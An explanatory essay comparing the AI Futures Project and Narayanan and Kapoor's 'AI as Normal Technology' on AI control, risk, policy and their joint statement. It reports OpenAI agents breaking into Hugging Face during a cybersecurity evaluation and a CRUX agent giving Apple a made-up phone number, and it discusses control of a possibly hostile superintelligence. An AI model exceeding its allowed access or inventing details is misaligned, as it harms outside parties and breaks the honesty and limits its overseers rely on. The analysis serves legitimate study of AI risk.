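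The AI Futures Project is less confident that companies would be so careful, and points to the release of the "MechaHitler" version of Grok. But its main objection rests on an analogy from the computer scientist James Mickens. Good passwords and a little caution will stop most attackers, but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence agency. Organisations facing an enemy like that must also make sure their own people are not secretly working for it. The group compares this to alignment, and says a hostile superintelligence would be more like Mossad than like an ordinary hacker.

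The analogy works only if AI becomes far more capable than it is now. The group accepts that control is useful while AI is close to human level, and that it might work indefinitely if AI remained as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. So the two sides disagree about control largely because they disagree about capability. The analogy still partly applies to weaker AI, since intelligence agencies vet employees who are no cleverer than their managers. But agencies also restrict what each employee can see, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't oppose alignment, so the example supports using both alignment and control.

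Control of AI systems has already failed at least once. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that control doesn't seem particularly hard. It doesn't show that control is impossible, because better safeguards might have prevented the break-in.

### Speculative risks

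Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help determine whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. They argue that nuclear war is different because its probability mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, so more observation would not remove much of the uncertainty.

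The AI Futures Project calls the distinction incoherent. It points out that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On Metaculus, a quarter of them put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower, and a quarter put it at 40% or higher. Someone who knew the future would put each risk at either 0% or 100%. Everyone else lacks facts that could be decisive, such as whether China plans to invade Taiwan, in the case of nuclear war, or whether future AI will pursue its own goals, in the case of AI.

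The Metaculus figures are weak evidence for this charge because they show disagreement about the size of the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is about whether there is any risk at all. The second argument is better, and suggests a difference of degree.

Even if the distinction holds, it may not matter much for decisions that can't wait. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a risk is zero and a 50% chance that it is 10%. The overall probability of disaster is 5%, the same as for a risk known to be 5%, so precautions are worth just as much. Research is more valuable in the first case, though, because it might show that the precautions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the calculation, since they think nobody has a sound basis for assigning such probabilities to AI risks. But they don't say that a risk should count as zero if its probability can't be reliably estimated.

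Nor do they advise policymakers to ignore it. The AI Futures Project admits that it is inferring that they do, and writes that Narayanan and Kapoor "make no explicit recommendations". But they devote the last part of their essay to policy. They recommend funding research on risks, monitoring how people use AI and how it fails, and taking steps now to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They do give catastrophic misalignment a lower priority, writing that if AI is normal technology, inequality, mass surveillance and similar harms are far more important.

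The AI Futures Project also compares Narayanan and Kapoor's attitude to the early response to COVID-19. On 3 March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated from the virus's rapid spread, while "base-raters" doubted the worst scenarios because most of the world usually changes slowly. The growthers were right. The group admits that other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, but says that people should act on their best guess and not treat great uncertainty as safety.

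This is a good argument against waiting for proof, but less clearly one against Narayanan and Kapoor, who complain that governments spend far too little on preventing pandemics. Stronger health systems would have helped in 2020 whichever camp was right, and Narayanan and Kapoor want the same kind of preparation for AI.

### Preparing for a distant problem

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to say what might come after the world they describe, in which AI is much more advanced than today but still normal. They compare this to predicting electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project notes that electrification came about 50 to 100 years after industrialisation, and guesses that Narayanan and Kapoor think more radical change is about that far off. They have never given such a figure, and the group acknowledges that they might mean 25 years or 200.

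The group argues that people should prepare even on that timescale. It points to problems that earlier generations could have made easier, such as climate change, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing. It concedes that preparing for distant dangers is harder and less likely to work, but says it can still be worthwhile when the danger is grave and will arrive within our children's lifetimes.

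These examples leave out the main difficulty that Narayanan and Kapoor raise, which is preparing for a technology before knowing what it will look like. People knew decades ago that they could build more houses or prescribe fewer antibiotics, but an official in 1800 could not have written useful safety rules for power stations. AI today is probably somewhere in between, since researchers can study deception and loss of control in existing systems but don't know how well the lessons will apply to later ones. That favours early research and flexible institutions over detailed rules for technology that doesn't exist yet.

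### Resilience or nonproliferation

The clearest conflict over policy is about who should have powerful AI. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm. They divide resilience policies into four kinds and say three would help whatever happens: protecting democratic institutions, building technical and government expertise, and developing specific defences such as early warning systems. The fourth kind includes promoting competition and openly released models. They admit that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course.

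Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which limits who can build or obtain powerful AI through measures like export controls, licences and bans on open models. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such AI is already widespread, and that falling costs would force governments to adopt increasingly harsh restrictions. They also think relying on a few models would create single points of failure, much as Microsoft Windows' dominance helped computer worms spread in the 2000s. If one of those models leaked, a society that had counted on keeping it secret would be badly prepared.

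The AI Futures Project doubts that spreading AI more widely would help governments respond to surprises. It asks whether governments could tighten financial sanctions more easily after a terrorist attack in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The group also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving big companies alone. It expects those companies to reach dangerous capabilities first and would direct most restrictions at them, or seek treaties between countries. It thinks this would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of misalignment.

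The bank example shows why central control helps when a government knows what it wants to do and can trust the institutions it controls. It helps much less if those institutions are the source of the problem. The choice therefore depends partly on whether the greater danger comes from many people misusing AI or from a few very powerful systems.

Narayanan and Kapoor returned to misuse in a May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished AI's misuse from its slow spread through the economy. Even if industries take decades to reorganise around AI, a criminal with access to a dangerous capability could use it immediately, so slow diffusion is no reason to delay defences against misuse.

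The AI Futures Project has since made its own proposals in "AI 2040: Plan A" in July and "How to pace the US frontier" in August. The second is about how fast the leading American developers should advance, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to focus on how people deploy and use AI.

International agreement may be the hardest part of any plan to slow AI down. Alexander wrote in July that his movement had put its money and energy into a treaty between the United States and China, with technical checks on what data centres are doing. When he used two AI forecasting systems to estimate the chance of such a treaty, he got 1% and 2.2%. He said the question was probably outside what they predict well, but admitted that it looked bad to reject their forecasts the first time they seriously conflicted with his views.

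## How the two sides argued, and what they agreed on

Narayanan and Kapoor debated members of the AI Futures Project in person before the group wrote its rebuttal. A closed workshop followed the debate, and Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide in which they declined to answer most of the rebuttal. By the end of 2025, they had written a joint statement with three of the group's members.

### The debates and the workshop

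Kokotajlo debated Kapoor and Narayanan separately. Lifland debated Kapoor on 6 May 2025 at an event run by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. According to dkalish, in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible but thought rapid progress much more likely. Both wanted more transparency about what models can do and a government better prepared for shocks such as job losses. But Kapoor thought people would keep an important role in checking AI's work, while Lifland expected AI to take over the checking after a brief transition.

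Talking face to face also led Kokotajlo to make a concession that would be unlikely in a written rebuttal. Narayanan and Kapoor call the technical predictions in his 2021 forecast, "What 2026 looks like", "eerily accurate", but write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that its predictions about society were mostly wrong about the direction of change. Kokotajlo admitted as much in a podcast discussion with one of them. The forecast's mixed record supports their view that AI's social effects are harder to predict than its capabilities.

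In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop on automating AI research. Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini attended. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none, according to a note in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the joint statement that followed.

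CSET's own account, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), is less positive. It reports that participants easily talked past each other because they had different expectations of how automation would proceed. Some expected AI to take over more and more of the research until people were no longer involved. Others expected research to keep needing new kinds of work that only people could do. Each side could also explain away evidence against its view. If a model struggles to use a mouse and keyboard, one person sees a lasting weakness and another sees poor software that somebody will soon fix. Participants still broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and worth preparing for.

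Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the dispute in advance. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, helps explain why. Suppose AI does a share *a* of research work 100 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. Research overall then goes 1/((1 − *a*) + *a*/100) times as fast. When *a* is 50%, that is about twice as fast. If AI then stalls at 60%, the speedup will be about 2.5, but if it gets to 99%, the speedup will be about 50. Someone who measures a doubling can't tell which will happen. The two sides are in roughly this position, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

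### The rebuttal and the refusal to answer it

The AI Futures Project wrote its rebuttal to supplement the debates. It names the theses it disputes and quotes the essay at length before replying, so readers can judge whether the replies are fair. It also describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents", since both sides support transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation.

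Narayanan and Kapoor thanked Alexander for a good-faith effort but wrote that it "mostly talks past us". They said he had misidentified the cruxes, the points on which their wider view depends. Recursive self-improvement, for example, is a crux for the AI Futures Project but not for them. They expected a point-by-point reply to talk past him in turn. They preferred moderated conversations, and had held eight to ten in the past year, because people can clear up misunderstandings immediately and ask stupid questions more freely if they can edit the recording before anyone else hears it.

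None of this contradicts the 75% figure, which is mostly about policy. People can want the same whistleblower law for quite different reasons.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best example of the rebuttal missing one of their premises concerns forecasting. The rebuttal argues that AI should have room to do better than humans because evolution on the African savanna did not select for the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has a whole section arguing that biology does not limit human ability. They ask whether Alexander thinks they expect a time-traveller from the savanna to predict elections. The complaint is fair about that passage but not about the whole argument, since the rebuttal also cites the progress that human forecasters have made.

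By declining to reply in full, Narayanan and Kapoor also left some simple factual objections unanswered. They had written that AI safety research focuses heavily on harmful capabilities, and asked for more funding for questions that matter if AI is normal technology. The AI Futures Project answered that papers on subjects like bias and fairness outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at major AI conferences, a claim anyone can check whatever their worldview. The group also objected that the essay plays down arms races while leaving military AI out of its analysis. The guide addresses neither point.

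The two sides came closest to arguing about method when they discussed dates. Members of the AI Futures Project often asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027. When the two answered that it would look much like 2025, the group asked about 2035 or 2045. In its rebuttal, the group complains that they would not give a probability of transformative AI by any date, and it saw the lack of concrete scenarios as a defect in their framework. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within" the group's worldview. They think people's choices could lead to radically different futures, and they intend their essay partly as advice on which to choose.

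Lifland defended scenarios on other grounds in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). Lifland accepted that vague claims are more likely to be true, but said that working through the details gives people specific hypotheses, which are valuable even when any one of them is unlikely.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reason not to write a story about 2045, but less reason to withhold a probability. Someone can put the chance that AI will outperform people at nearly every job by 2045 at 5% without describing how it would happen. Narayanan and Kapoor went some way towards giving a forecast in the joint statement, where they wrote that they expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years. That is close to what the AI Futures Project had guessed they believed.

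### The joint statement

Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published the statement in Asterisk magazine on 12 November. Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft based on conversations with the others. Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen then rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Alexander was not an author.

Much of the discussion depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. The table lists the main points the two sides agree on and what they still disagree about.

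| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology and will spread fairly gradually | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think it might stop being normal somewhat earlier |
| Strong AGI within a decade | The world would not be normal at all | Whether this is likely |
| Benchmarks | AI may match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028 | How much this reveals about real work |
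| Alignment | It is unsolved, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Whether other kinds of control would work on strong AGI |
| A secret intelligence explosion | It would be dangerous, and governments should look out for one | Whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion at all |

The authors also oppose giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test systems during and after training, and governments to build more technical expertise. They call for stronger whistleblower protection and for "safe harbours" that would let independent researchers test AI without fear of legal trouble.

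Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade. This may be the most useful statement in the exchange because it gives a way to test their view, though the view could take until 2035 to fail.

Much of the rest is too hedged to test. None of the authors would be "that surprised" if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris by the end of 2029, but presumably none would be very surprised if it could. They think it "possible" that AI will master the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but they wouldn't be proved wrong if it didn't. They expect automating parts of AI research to speed up progress, "but not dramatically so", and don't say whether the doubling that METR estimated would count as dramatic.

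### The agreement a year later

One shared expectation in the statement, that AI won't be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI arrives, soon looked doubtful. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues, criticised Google for claiming that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916 without releasing the code or the lengthy prompt. But they accepted that there was mounting evidence of agents working on certain kinds of task for very long periods, with little or no help, without getting stuck or confused.

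The authors also expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science". Two mathematical proofs have already tested this prediction. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. He worked with Claude and guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In December, Google DeepMind agents guided by a mathematician proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (2026).

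People seem to have contributed less to the solution of the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. Matemáticas y sus fronteras, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), reports that an internal Anthropic model found the argument and that the company's researchers then confirmed it. This is independent discovery in the ordinary sense, even if people chose the problem. So for mathematics, the expectation both sides shared failed more than two years early, though Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had said that they agreed with it "only barely".

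It is less clear whether the statement has failed for science in general, partly because it doesn't define "science" or "independently". Programs can check proofs but not whether a research question is worth pursuing. In July 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and others published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the study in which the original researchers rejected the agents' work on two unpublished questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day of a six-day experiment and finished with more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their papers, the agents mostly added caveats.

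Policy has moved towards the list that both sides agreed on. In its rebuttal, the AI Futures Project said that no bill on catastrophic misalignment had become law. By the end of 2026, three states had laws on the safety of the most advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From January 2027, New York will require safety frameworks, as well as incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The statement can't have caused all of this, since California passed its law before the statement came out.

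These laws match the statement on published safety measures, whistleblowers and, in Illinois, audits, though an annual audit is much less than testing each system during training. The laws fall further short on detecting a secret intelligence explosion. Governments would most need to know how far companies have automated their own research, and Toner and colleagues found that SB 53 does little to reveal this. They suggest tracking the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. The invariant subspace result came from an internal model, and the public learned of it because Anthropic chose to publish it. METR's study of Anthropic also depended on the company's cooperation.

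### What the debate left out

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, thinks both camps miss something important. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, he writes that they argue mainly about how quickly AI will have widespread effects and whether it will develop dangerous aims of its own. He would compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, which also process huge amounts of information and change how people deal with one another. He says new technologies spread slowly partly because people fight over who will benefit from the changes they require. He thinks this view is much easier to reach from Narayanan and Kapoor's position than from AI 2027, but that the two, as computer scientists, have little to say about the social consequences.

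The joint statement supports his point. It describes the spread of AI through the economy as generally good, and none of its eleven points is about who will gain or lose. Two camps looking for common ground were perhaps unlikely to find it on that question, but governments will face it whichever camp is right.

### The missing shared metrics

The statement ends with a promise of metrics that would help show which future is coming. As of December 2026, the two groups do not seem to have published any together. The nearest thing is CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), which Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. In CRUX, researchers give AI agents long, messy real-world tasks and then study in detail what the agents did.

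Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues say CRUX's 17 researchers have a range of expectations about AI. The group includes Helen Toner and Steve Newman, who helped organise the CSET workshop, but nobody from the AI Futures Project. The closest connection is Shoshannah Tekofsky of AI Digest, which Lifland co-founded, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland.

In the first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into the App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes. It needed one avoidable intervention, when it lost track of some login details, and it gave Apple a made-up phone number. Apple took ten days to approve the app. The experiment cost roughly $1,000, of which about $975 was spent checking whether Apple had decided.

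Either side could cite this result as support. The agent handled much of the paperwork that usually makes publishing software slow, as the AI Futures Project would expect. But the process still took ten days because of a delay outside the AI system, the kind of delay Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize. CRUX is useful for finding out what AI can do now, but it wasn't designed to test which forecast is right.

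When Kapoor and Narayanan published the later study of open-ended research, they acknowledged that their known position on self-improvement might have influenced how they conducted it, and said they would like "adversarial collaborators" on the core team in future. Members of the AI Futures Project would be obvious candidates. If both sides wrote down what they expected before each experiment, they would also begin to produce the dated predictions that the joint statement mostly lacks.
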